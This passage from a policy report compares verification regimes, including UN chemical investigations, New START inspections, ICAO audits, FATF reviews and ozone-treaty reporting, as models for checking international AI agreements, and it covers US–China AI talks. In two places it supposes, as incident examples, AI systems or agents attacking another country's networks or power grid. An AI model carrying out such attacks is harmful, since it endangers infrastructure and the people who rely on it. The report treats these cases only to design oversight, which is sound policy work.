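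Its most important use was in Syria in 2013. The government and several other states requested an investigation in March, but the team did not enter the country until August because the UN and Syria could not agree on access. The team happened to be in Damascus when the Ghouta attack took place, and it confirmed the use of sarin less than four weeks later. *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, an inspector's account, explains that the task was to examine the allegations critically, "not to find a perpetrator". The case shows that borrowed experts can work quickly once a government admits them, but may wait months for access.

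The procedure is now under political pressure. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other states asked for a review of its rules, which date from 1989, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Science has changed a lot since 1989, so there is a reasonable case for an update, but a review could also let governments limit the Secretary-General's freedom to act.

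A similar procedure for AI could send experts on loan to investigate a serious incident, such as an AI system's attack on another country's networks. It would be less useful for checking a limit on training, because it starts only after people notice an event, and a secret training run may produce nothing noticeable until it is too late.

The other tool is Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. States had six months to report to a committee of the Council on what they had done. By April 2006, 18 months after the deadline, 129 had reported. By 2022, 185 of 193 had reported at least once. That rate is far higher than the one for the biological treaty's reports, but the treaty's rate counts only reports for a single year.

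A small group of experts enters the information in a standard table for each country, showing which laws exist and which are missing. The committee uses these tables to find gaps and to match countries that need help with those that offer it. It does not rule on compliance with them, and it has no inspectors. Laws are also missing where a treaty has its own verifier. The OPCW found that only 14 of the 24 states taking part in a UN conference on the Middle East had comprehensive laws on the chemical treaty.

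This model would suit an AI agreement that required every country to license large data centres or report chip sales. Within a few years, officials could learn which countries had no law and needed help drafting one, but not whether a government enforced its law or secretly broke it.

### Trade secrets and managed access

AI developers will raise the same objection about trade secrets that drug companies raised in 2001. The chemical treaty deals with it through managed access, rules that let the host hide sensitive things as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

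In a challenge inspection, the host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. At a site with many similar buildings, it can ask inspectors to choose a few at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. For example, it might let one inspector look briefly into a room that is closed to the rest of the team.

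Chemical weapons inspectors use instruments that compare a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty, and the software can hide everything except a match. A company with a secret new drug can therefore show that it is not making sarin without revealing the drug.

Confidential computing would aim at the same result for AI by showing inspectors only the outcome of an agreed test. It should work best for checks on compute, where the question is as narrow as whether a sample contains sarin. It is less suitable for evaluations, because people testing a model often have to follow up on strange answers, whereas chemists have a list of what they are looking for.

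Some chemical inspection rules would need to change for AI. An AI inspector would learn very little from a room of covered machines and logged-off computers. Chemical evidence can also survive for years. In Syria, inspectors found traces of a chemical warfare agent in samples from buried, decaying barrels. A deleted training log leaves no such traces, so data centres would have to keep sealed records before any inspector asked for them. Leaks would also be more serious, because a competitor who steals a chemical recipe still has to build a plant, while someone who steals a model's weights can use them as soon as they have enough chips.

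The chemical industry's support mattered as much as the treaty's rules. American manufacturers helped design the inspections, tested them at their own plants and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty, partly because its trade restrictions would have hurt them if the United States had not joined. AI companies that say they want an international agreement could do the same now by letting outsiders practise inspections in a working data centre and recording which secrets the inspectors needed to see.

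## Verification by the parties themselves, from New START to the US–China AI talks

The United States and China could also check each other without any international body. Their companies control most of the world's frontier compute, so an agreement between the two would cover most of what a global verifier would inspect. The American government might also accept such an agreement more easily, since it rejects global governance of AI but is willing to discuss the technology with Beijing. Washington and Moscow checked limits on each other's nuclear weapons this way for decades, most recently under the New START treaty.

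### How New START worked

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location and identifying number of each. Between lists, it notified the other whenever it moved, converted or destroyed one, usually within five days, so each side had an up-to-date account of the other's forces.

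To test that account, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other places, such as storage sites and repair plants. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival and named the base only after landing. At a missile base, officers told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Counting the warheads on one missile proved little about the others, but a false list was risky because the hosts could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

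Each side used national technical means, its own satellites and other intelligence tools, to monitor the places that inspectors did not visit. Both promised not to interfere with the other's tools or hide weapons from them. A satellite image of a missile at a base other than the one listed would have shown that the list was wrong.

Disagreements went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which met in private and could decide only what both governments accepted. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes, and the commission never settled the matter.

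The two countries carried out 328 inspections between April 2011 and March 2020, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each country was allowed 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them over the first nine treaty years, so both sides used nearly every visit they were allowed. These visits were routine and implied no accusation, unlike challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which no member has ever requested.

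The first inspections under New START came a year after the two presidents signed it, compared with almost four and a half years for the OPCW. Military agencies on both sides carried out the inspections, so nobody had to found a new organisation. But those agencies already had trained inspectors from an earlier treaty that expired in 2009. The United States and China have no experience of inspecting each other.

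### How it broke down

Both sides stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, while the two were discussing how to resume them, Russia closed its bases to American inspectors. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States on equal terms. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and blamed American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would respect the treaty's limits, but it stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

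Neither side had caught the other hiding a large arsenal. The inspections ended because of the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the warhead count. Satellites only partly replaced them. The State Department later reported that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit but might at times have exceeded it slightly.

New START expired in February 2026. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump wants a new deal that includes China. But China, with just over 600 warheads, has little reason to accept limits when the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Washington and Moscow can still monitor each other by satellite, and they still have a 1988 agreement under which they announce long-range missile launches in advance. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but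 the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement.

States can also shut out an international agency, as Iran and North Korea have done, but the IAEA still reports to its members on what it can no longer monitor in Iran. After Russia suspended its participation in New START, no neutral body could report on the treaty in the same way, and other countries had to rely on what each side claimed about the other.

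### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The two governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, they formally established it and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are almost identical except that China's still uses "AI". Both give the purpose as to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

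Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance, in remarks quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

The incident channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. For example, if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid, the channel could help the first country's government explain quickly that this was not a deliberate attack. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster, cited Reuters in reporting that the channel was still not operating in mid-November. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

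That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, says neither side has explained how it would work.

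None of these steps involves verification. In the dialogue, officials exchange opinions. The channel would carry only what a government chose to report. Shared testing methods would help each country test its own models without giving it access to the other's. The understanding on military AI is at least a commitment, but it would be extremely difficult to check, because an outsider has almost no way to tell from an air strike whether an officer or a program chose the target. The guardrails might need verification if they turn out to include limits.

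Talks could still lead to something stronger. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI incidents, drawing lessons from the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They argue that such channels survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Even so, China cancelled meetings in those talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. It also declined to follow up a 2023 meeting on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to the island. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

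### Three inspections or seven

If negotiations begin, the terms of inspection could decide their outcome, as they did in 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air or under water, but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors, and at first asked for about 20 visits a year.

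In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow two or three inspections, though he suspected that inspections were a cover for spying. Earlier conversations between negotiators had led him to believe that President Kennedy would accept this number. The Americans denied having suggested so few and came down only to seven. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his own government to accept three and now looked foolish.

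The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. They had also barely negotiated what an inspection would involve, such as how large an area the inspectors could search, which might have mattered as much as the number. There were other obstacles too. Weapons laboratories on both sides wanted to keep testing, and the US Senate might have rejected a treaty even with seven inspections. In August 1963 the two sides signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they needed no inspectors. They then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

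For data centres, the effect of the number is easy to calculate. Suppose a country declares 50 large sites and its rival chooses which to visit at random. This is the chance that the rival visits a site involved in a forbidden training run at least once in a year:

| Visits a year | Run uses one site | Run uses five sites |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 7 | 14% | 55% |
| 18 | 36% | 90% |

So the difference between three and seven would be worth arguing about. But if the operator can erase all evidence of a run afterwards, inspectors have to reach the right site while the run is under way. A 29-day run occupies 8% of the year, and in that case even 18 visits would catch a run at a single site only about 3% of the time. Negotiators would do better to trade some visits for sealed records and permanent instruments, which inspectors could check whenever they came.

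### How the two countries might inspect each other's data centres

Most parts of New START have a counterpart for AI. Each government would give the other a register of its large data centres and the serial numbers of their chips. It would notify the other before moving many chips, opening a new site or starting a training run above an agreed size. Inspectors would count chips at randomly chosen sites and check the jointly approved instruments that monitor workloads. Each government would also use satellites to look for undeclared construction. A joint commission would handle discrepancies, but it would have to meet within days to stop a forbidden run.

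Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left the gates, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A similar arrangement at the largest data centres could let inspectors respond to a broken seal or an unexplained gap in the records within hours.

If governments inspected each other directly instead of through an agency, each could use its own intelligence to choose which sites to visit without revealing secrets to an international staff. But every inspector would work for the host's main rival, so companies would have more reason to fear theft of their model weights.

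The register could be a problem for China because an accurate one would show how many restricted American chips the country has. The Straits Times mentions scrutiny of alleged smuggling of advanced AI chips. Beijing might refuse to provide a register unless Washington promised not to use it to enforce export controls. But on 16 November the American government had tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

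The two countries' unequal positions would also make it hard to agree on limits. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right, a common ceiling on training runs would restrict American companies first, while a freeze on the number of chips would make China's shortage permanent. Limits were simpler to agree on for New START because the American and Russian arsenals were similar in size.

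### What other countries would gain and lose

If a US–China agreement led both countries to build dangerous AI systems more slowly, other countries would benefit without paying for the inspections. But they would have no say in the limits and little way of knowing whether either side kept them. Under New START, the public saw mainly weapons totals, while the two governments kept the detailed lists between themselves. If Washington and Beijing accused each other of cheating, Kenya or Germany could not send its own inspectors to find out who was right.

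Some third countries would have to take part anyway, because they host data centres or make chips. In 1987 five European countries that hosted American missiles, or had prepared a base for them, agreed to let Soviet inspectors visit the bases. Gulf states that host American-owned data centres could sign similar agreements. An agreement with Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, would be much harder because Beijing claims the island. The two sides might instead have to check chip numbers using the sales records of American chip designers.

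The United States is already organising suppliers without China. In November it and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against theft and smuggling, VOA reported. Such a group could help trace chips for a future agreement. China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings, so Beijing would probably not trust the group's figures without checking them.

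### Adding an outside body later

Two rivals can start by inspecting each other and bring in an international agency afterwards. Brazil and Argentina, which had both kept parts of their nuclear programmes closed to outsiders, created a joint agency in July 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. Five months later they signed an agreement, in force since 1994, that also admitted the IAEA. Both had recently returned to civilian rule and neither had a nuclear weapon, so they had less to hide than two countries competing for the lead in AI.

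From 1996 to 2002, the United States and Russia worked with the IAEA on ways to verify material from dismantled warheads without revealing the warheads' designs. The technical work made progress, but the two governments never put the system into use.

An AI agreement could make the later step easier by using declaration formats and instruments that other states can adopt, and by letting the parties invite an outside body if both agree. That body could begin by storing sealed copies of the registers and opening them only if a dispute arose. Even this would need approval from the US government, which does not want its talks with China to become global governance.

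## Aviation audits and money-laundering reviews, which check governments rather than companies

An international body can also check the governments that supervise companies rather than the companies themselves. In civil aviation and finance, outside reviewers examine a country's regulator, and the regulator inspects the country's own airlines or banks. For AI, American officials would inspect American developers and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones, while foreign auditors would assess only how well the officials did their job. Companies would not have to admit inspectors from a rival country, whereas they would under a US–China agreement modelled on New START.

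The arrangement is also cheap, because a small team can assess a regulator that oversees hundreds of companies. But the team learns about those companies mostly through the regulator. Auditors can usually tell when a regulator is weak, but they may not notice when it is covering for a company.

### Aviation's late start

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on civil aviation in about a month in late 1944, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, which sets common safety standards. Each state certifies its own airlines and pilots, and other states accept those certificates if they meet the standards. For about half a century, ICAO did not check whether the certificates met its standards.

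In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its own assessments of whether foreign regulators met ICAO's standards. ICAO followed with voluntary assessments and then, in 1999, with audits for all its members. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* attributes the programme to a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s, which growing traffic threatened to worsen. ICAO's assembly created the programme by resolution, without amending the treaty. An existing body could therefore gain an audit power fairly easily once its members wanted one, though ICAO's members took 55 years to reach that point.

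### From the questionnaire to the score

ICAO chooses which states to audit based on risk, considering their earlier audit results, how much aviation they have and their progress on known problems. Each selected state submits its laws and procedures in advance. Auditors, many of them on loan from other governments, then visit the regulator, interview its staff and look through its files, for instance to see whether inspectors examined an airline before certifying it.

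The auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each answer as satisfactory or not, and calculate a score called effective implementation:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A country that builds no aircraft can skip the questions about aircraft design. If 750 questions apply to a country and it satisfies the auditors on 515, it scores 68.7%, which is also the world average ICAO reported for the end of 2024.

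ICAO raises a state's score only after checking that the state has fixed a problem. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023, and a team returned in April 2026 to verify its corrections, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported. The new score was 91.45%, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*.

The world average has risen slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to the 69% that ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* gives for 2025. Small changes from year to year mean little, since ICAO (2025) also gave the average for the end of 2024 as 67.7%, a point lower than its other report. National scores change much more. Oman's rose from 60.47% in 2020 to 95.95%, according to Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. But a good result can go out of date. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, scores rose in 50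 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.

The scores for individual parts of the system are more revealing than the average:

| Part of the safety system | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
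| Continuing inspection | 58.6% | 63.1% | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Fixing safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 70.5% | 35.7% |

Western and Central African states have almost caught up with Europe on aviation law, but they score only half as well as Europe on fixing the problems they find. A government can copy another country's law in a few months, but it needs money and trained people to inspect airlines, and political backing to ground one.

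### Serious concerns and old audits

An average score can hide a dangerous gap, so ICAO handles the worst findings separately. It declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline or other operator work without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. The state gets a short time to correct the problem before ICAO tells all its other members, and if the concern persists, ICAO also makes it public. The concern is about the state's oversight, and ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, the website that publishes each country's scores, cautions that it does not necessarily mean a particular airline is unsafe.

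ICAO identified eleven of these concerns from 2022 to 2024. At the end of 2024, nine were unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Naming Russia shows that ICAO can publish a finding against a permanent member of the Security Council. But Western sanctions had already cut Russian airlines off from many foreign markets after the invasion of Ukraine, so the finding could do Russia little further harm.

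ICAO publishes less about its companion audits of airport and airline security. At the end of 2024, 24 serious concerns from these audits were outstanding in 11 states, and ICAO posted them only on a secure website for governments. An auditor of AI regulators would also have to choose what to make public. It could reasonably disclose that a country has no licensing law, but a report on how easily someone could steal a developer's model weights would help thieves.

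By the end of 2024, ICAO had done safety audits of 187 of its 193 member states, all except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. But ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists only 20 activities in 2025, including follow-up work, and seven postponements. At that rate, each member would get a visit about every ten years. The programme increasingly depends on voluntary funding and borrowed staff. Its new head, Serkan Simitcioglu, sees a need to consider an age limit for audit results, but ICAO has not decided on one. An audit result for AI could be obsolete within a year.

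It is hard to say how many lives the audits have saved. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 despite much heavier traffic, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures. Short-term accident figures are a poor guide too. 2025 had fewer accidents than 2024 but more deaths, according to the ICAO announcement in EASA's *ICAO Analysis Reveals Major Priorities for Air Transport Safety* (2026). The number of catastrophes would provide even less evidence of whether an AI regime was working.

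### Who punishes a weak regulator

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but governments can keep a foreign airline out of their airports. The FAA sorts countries into two categories, and airlines from a country in the lower one cannot start new services to the United States, though they can usually keep their existing flights. The FAA has downgraded large countries, including India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021.

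The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban one airline or every airline that a particular state certifies. Most airlines on the list are there because the European Commission distrusts their regulator.

Thailand shows how these measures combine. In 2015 ICAO declared a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country later that year. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the higher rating until 2025. The threat to tourism and airline profits probably mattered more to the Thai government than the audit score. Foreign regulators could cite the audit to justify their restrictions, which made the restrictions look less like protectionism.

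### Money laundering: peer review without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty and no staff of inspectors. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and within nine months it published 40 recommendations against money laundering. These now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Countries turn them into national laws that require banks, for example, to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. In 2022, FATF had 39 members, and nine regional bodies extended its reviews to more than 200 countries and territories (FATF, 2022).

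Officials from other countries carry out most of the reviews. They read the laws of the country under review, then spend about two weeks interviewing its regulators, prosecutors, police and banks. The members discuss the draft report before FATF publishes it, and the country later reports on its progress.

Reviewers give one set of grades for technical compliance and another for effectiveness. The first set covers whether the country has the laws and powers that each recommendation requires. The second covers 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and courts confiscate the proceeds. Aviation auditors also look at practice, but FATF separates it more clearly from laws and powers.

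FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily written its 40 recommendations into laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Results were much worse in practice:

- 97% of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate effectiveness in getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering.
- Only 10% supervised those businesses effectively.
- 52% had adequate laws on revealing who really owns a company, but only 9% were substantially effective at it.

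Part of this gap comes from how FATF collected the figures. It updated the legal grades when countries passed new laws, but took the effectiveness grades from the original reviews, some of them years old. But the gap is too wide for that to be the main explanation. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach. Its European regional body found only moderate effectiveness on average in 2022, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022*.

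The same pattern is likely under an AI agreement. If auditors mainly reward new laws, governments will pass laws. A better test would be for auditors to follow a few cases through the regulator's files to see whether a developer reported a large training run, whether an official checked the figures, and whether the developer changed its plans when a model failed an evaluation.

### What listing does

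FATF's main penalty is publicity. It gives countries with serious weaknesses an action plan and puts them on a "grey list" until reviewers have confirmed the changes. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks other countries to take protective measures, which can include restricting financial dealings. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in 2022. FATF does not ask for penalties against grey-listed countries, but foreign banks may charge more, demand extra paperwork or stop doing business there.

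Estimates of the cost of grey-listing vary. Kida and Paetzold estimated in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that it reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect on international bank lending in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (2017). The studies used different measures and methods, and countries often end up on the list when investors already have other reasons to leave. A large loss is plausible for some countries, but the 7.6% average may not apply to any particular one.

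The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF required. She attributes much of the pressure to banks and investors. Pakistan, on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, passed a series of new laws and completed a 34-point plan to get off the list. Listing can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, such as migrants sending money home through a bank that foreign banks have stopped dealing with.

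FATF has been less forceful with powerful countries. It blacklisted Russia in 2000, when Russia was not a member, and admitted it in 2003. After Russia invaded Ukraine, FATF suspended its membership but did not put it on the blacklist or the grey list, though Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. FATF decides by consensus, so a few members can block a listing.

The United States received FATF's lowest grade in 2016 for its rules on company ownership, but did well enough in other areas to avoid the grey list. Partly in response, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. A year later, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

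### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues would combine these two systems in an International AI Organization. It would set minimum standards with national regulators and certify countries that had adopted the rules and shown they could enforce them. It would not certify companies or individual models.

As an example standard, they suggest that countries license frontier models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Countries without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, but their own courts and officials would impose any penalties.

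The main sanction would be the loss of market access. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting chips to that country. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, discussed earlier, relies only on stopping chip exports. An import ban could also put pressure on a country that makes its own chips but wants to sell AI services abroad.

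States often fail to punish a violator because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose certifying a country only if it restricts trade with violators. Members would then impose restrictions by default, and would have to organise to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues admit that this would be harder to agree on at the start, and that the departure of one large market could make the whole arrangement collapse.

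Trade penalties have a good record. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. The ozone treaty, for example, restricts trade with countries outside it. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions for safety and security, but a government might have to show that no milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think an AI trade ban would probably comply if it followed agreed international standards.

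### Would it work for AI?

Enforcing an import ban would be harder than keeping out an airline. An aircraft has to land somewhere, whereas a foreign engineer can use a model over the internet and leave no trace in the finished product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that trade rules would have to develop further. Customs officers could do little, but governments could require large companies to declare which AI services they use and penalize false declarations. That might be enough to affect a major developer's sales, even if many small users ignored the ban.

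Aviation and finance also have regulators worldwide, while only a few countries host frontier developers. Accurate audits of a hundred other countries would give little assurance if the audit of the United States or China was wrong. Certifying other countries would still be useful, because developers can build data centres abroad or move to a country with weaker rules. Like Belfield's agency, the organisation could miss a secret military training run, because the proposal covers only civilian AI.

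The national regulators that the auditors would judge are new or do not exist. Ansari found that the existing rules rely on developers' own compute figures, so an auditor could confirm that a regulator had collected the figures but not that they were true. Supporters can reply that many aviation regulators were also weak when the audits began, and that after 2014 they improved most in qualified staffing. ICAO also helps states correct their failures. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. An AI organisation could do the same, but it would first have to find enough experts. The countries with the most advanced developers would also be the least willing to let it monitor those companies directly.

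Even a highly rated regulator can depend too much on the companies it supervises. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The United States had scored well above the world average in its ICAO audit, but its regulator, the FAA, had left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees and had not fully understood the software that caused the crashes. AI regulators are even more likely to borrow expertise from developers, so auditors should check whether a regulator can run its own tests. It also helps if other countries can act on their own judgement, as China did when it grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States.

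The hardest problem is excluding a powerful state. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to give up American AI services that their companies use every day, and Washington could retaliate by imposing tariffs or withholding chips. China has a large enough home market to survive a partial ban. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in safe aviation but disagree more about AI. They suggest giving the most advanced AI states extra influence on the organisation's board, as the IAEA does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. This might persuade those states to join, but it would also help them resist an unfavourable finding.

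Importing countries could impose a penalty short of a total ban by copying the FAA, which lets existing services continue but refuses new ones. A developer from an uncertified country could keep selling the models it already offered, but not its next frontier model. This would disrupt the importing countries much less than giving up AI tools they already use, so they would be more likely to carry out the threat.

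## National reports and independent measurement under the ozone and climate treaties

Under the main UN treaties on the ozone layer and the climate, states report their own figures, and no inspectorate checks them on the ground, whereas aviation and financial reviewers visit the countries they assess. But the gases these treaties cover end up in air that anyone can sample, so scientists can sometimes test a country's figures without its permission. In the ozone treaty's best-known violation, they found emissions of thousands of tonnes a year of a banned chemical that no government had reported.

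### How the ozone treaty collects its numbers

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Later amendments added two groups of replacements: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate.

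By 30 September each year, every party reports what it produced and traded in the previous year. Leaving aside amounts that companies destroy or use up as raw material,

consumption = production + imports − exports.

The treaty's secretariat compares the result with the party's limit. The protocol has 198 parties (197 countries and the European Union). Of these, 170 (86%) reported their 2024 figures by the deadline, and 185 had reported about a month later, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). The parties formally declared four late reporters in non-compliance. Three then sent their figures, and by July 2026 only Armenia's were missing. By comparison, only about half the members of the biological weapons treaty submit their annual reports.

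Money explains part of the difference. The protocol's Multilateral Fund, which richer countries finance, pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals and supports the offices that collect their data. At one meeting in 2026, it approved projects worth more than $111 million. Trade rules also helped, because parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Now that every country has joined, this rule mainly affects states that have not accepted a later amendment.

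The secretariat can also check countries' trade reports against each other. For 2024, exporters named the destination of 99% of their exports, but importers named the source of only 72% of their imports, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The secretariat offered the import figures to 71 parties that others had listed as exporters, and only 25 wanted them. Even complete trade records would not reveal an illegal factory that sells to customers in its own country.

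### Bringing a state back into compliance

The Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties, handles possible violations. The secretariat, another party or the state concerned can raise a case, and the state normally gets three months to explain. The committee then recommends a response to the annual meeting of all parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

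Many apparent breaches turn out to be reporting mistakes. Zambia appeared to have exceeded its HFC limit for 2024, but it had counted some refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately. It corrected the figures using import records from its tax authority.

Israel did exceed its HCFC limit in 2024. It had lifted its import limits for defence and medical uses in November 2023 because of the war, and it reported the excess itself: 4.33 tonnes, weighted by harm to ozone, against a limit of 1.60. The committee asked for a plan, which arrived in March 2026 and included retiring old cooling systems by the end of 2027. UNEP recorded consumption of 0.47 tonnes for 2025, well within the limit. Consumption had therefore fallen before the committee saw the plan, so the procedure was only partly responsible for the recovery. The data showing the recovery also came from Israel.

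North Korea has been harder to deal with. Its own figures show that it exceeded its HCFC commitments in 2021, 2023 and 2024. After several cautions, the parties suspended HCFC trade with it in November 2025, the first time they had used their strongest type of measure. The suspension may have little effect, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. North Korea blames UN sanctions, which stopped the technical and financial help its plan depended on. The parties secure compliance largely by funding it, so they have few options when they cannot provide the money.

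The committee needs a country's invitation to collect information there. In July 2026 a secretariat official said that, as far as he knew, it had never done so. The committee is also exposed to political disputes. A disagreement over a nomination for an Eastern European seat held up the parties' meeting in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. Five of the committee's ten seats remained unsettled until an extraordinary meeting the following July.

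The cases of excess use before the committee in 2025 and 2026 all began with figures that states had submitted. If a government reports zero production, its figures give the committee no basis for opening a case.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam. Countries reported almost no production from 2006 on, and the Montreal Protocol required all of them to stop by 2010. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators would continue to leak the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as less of it remained.

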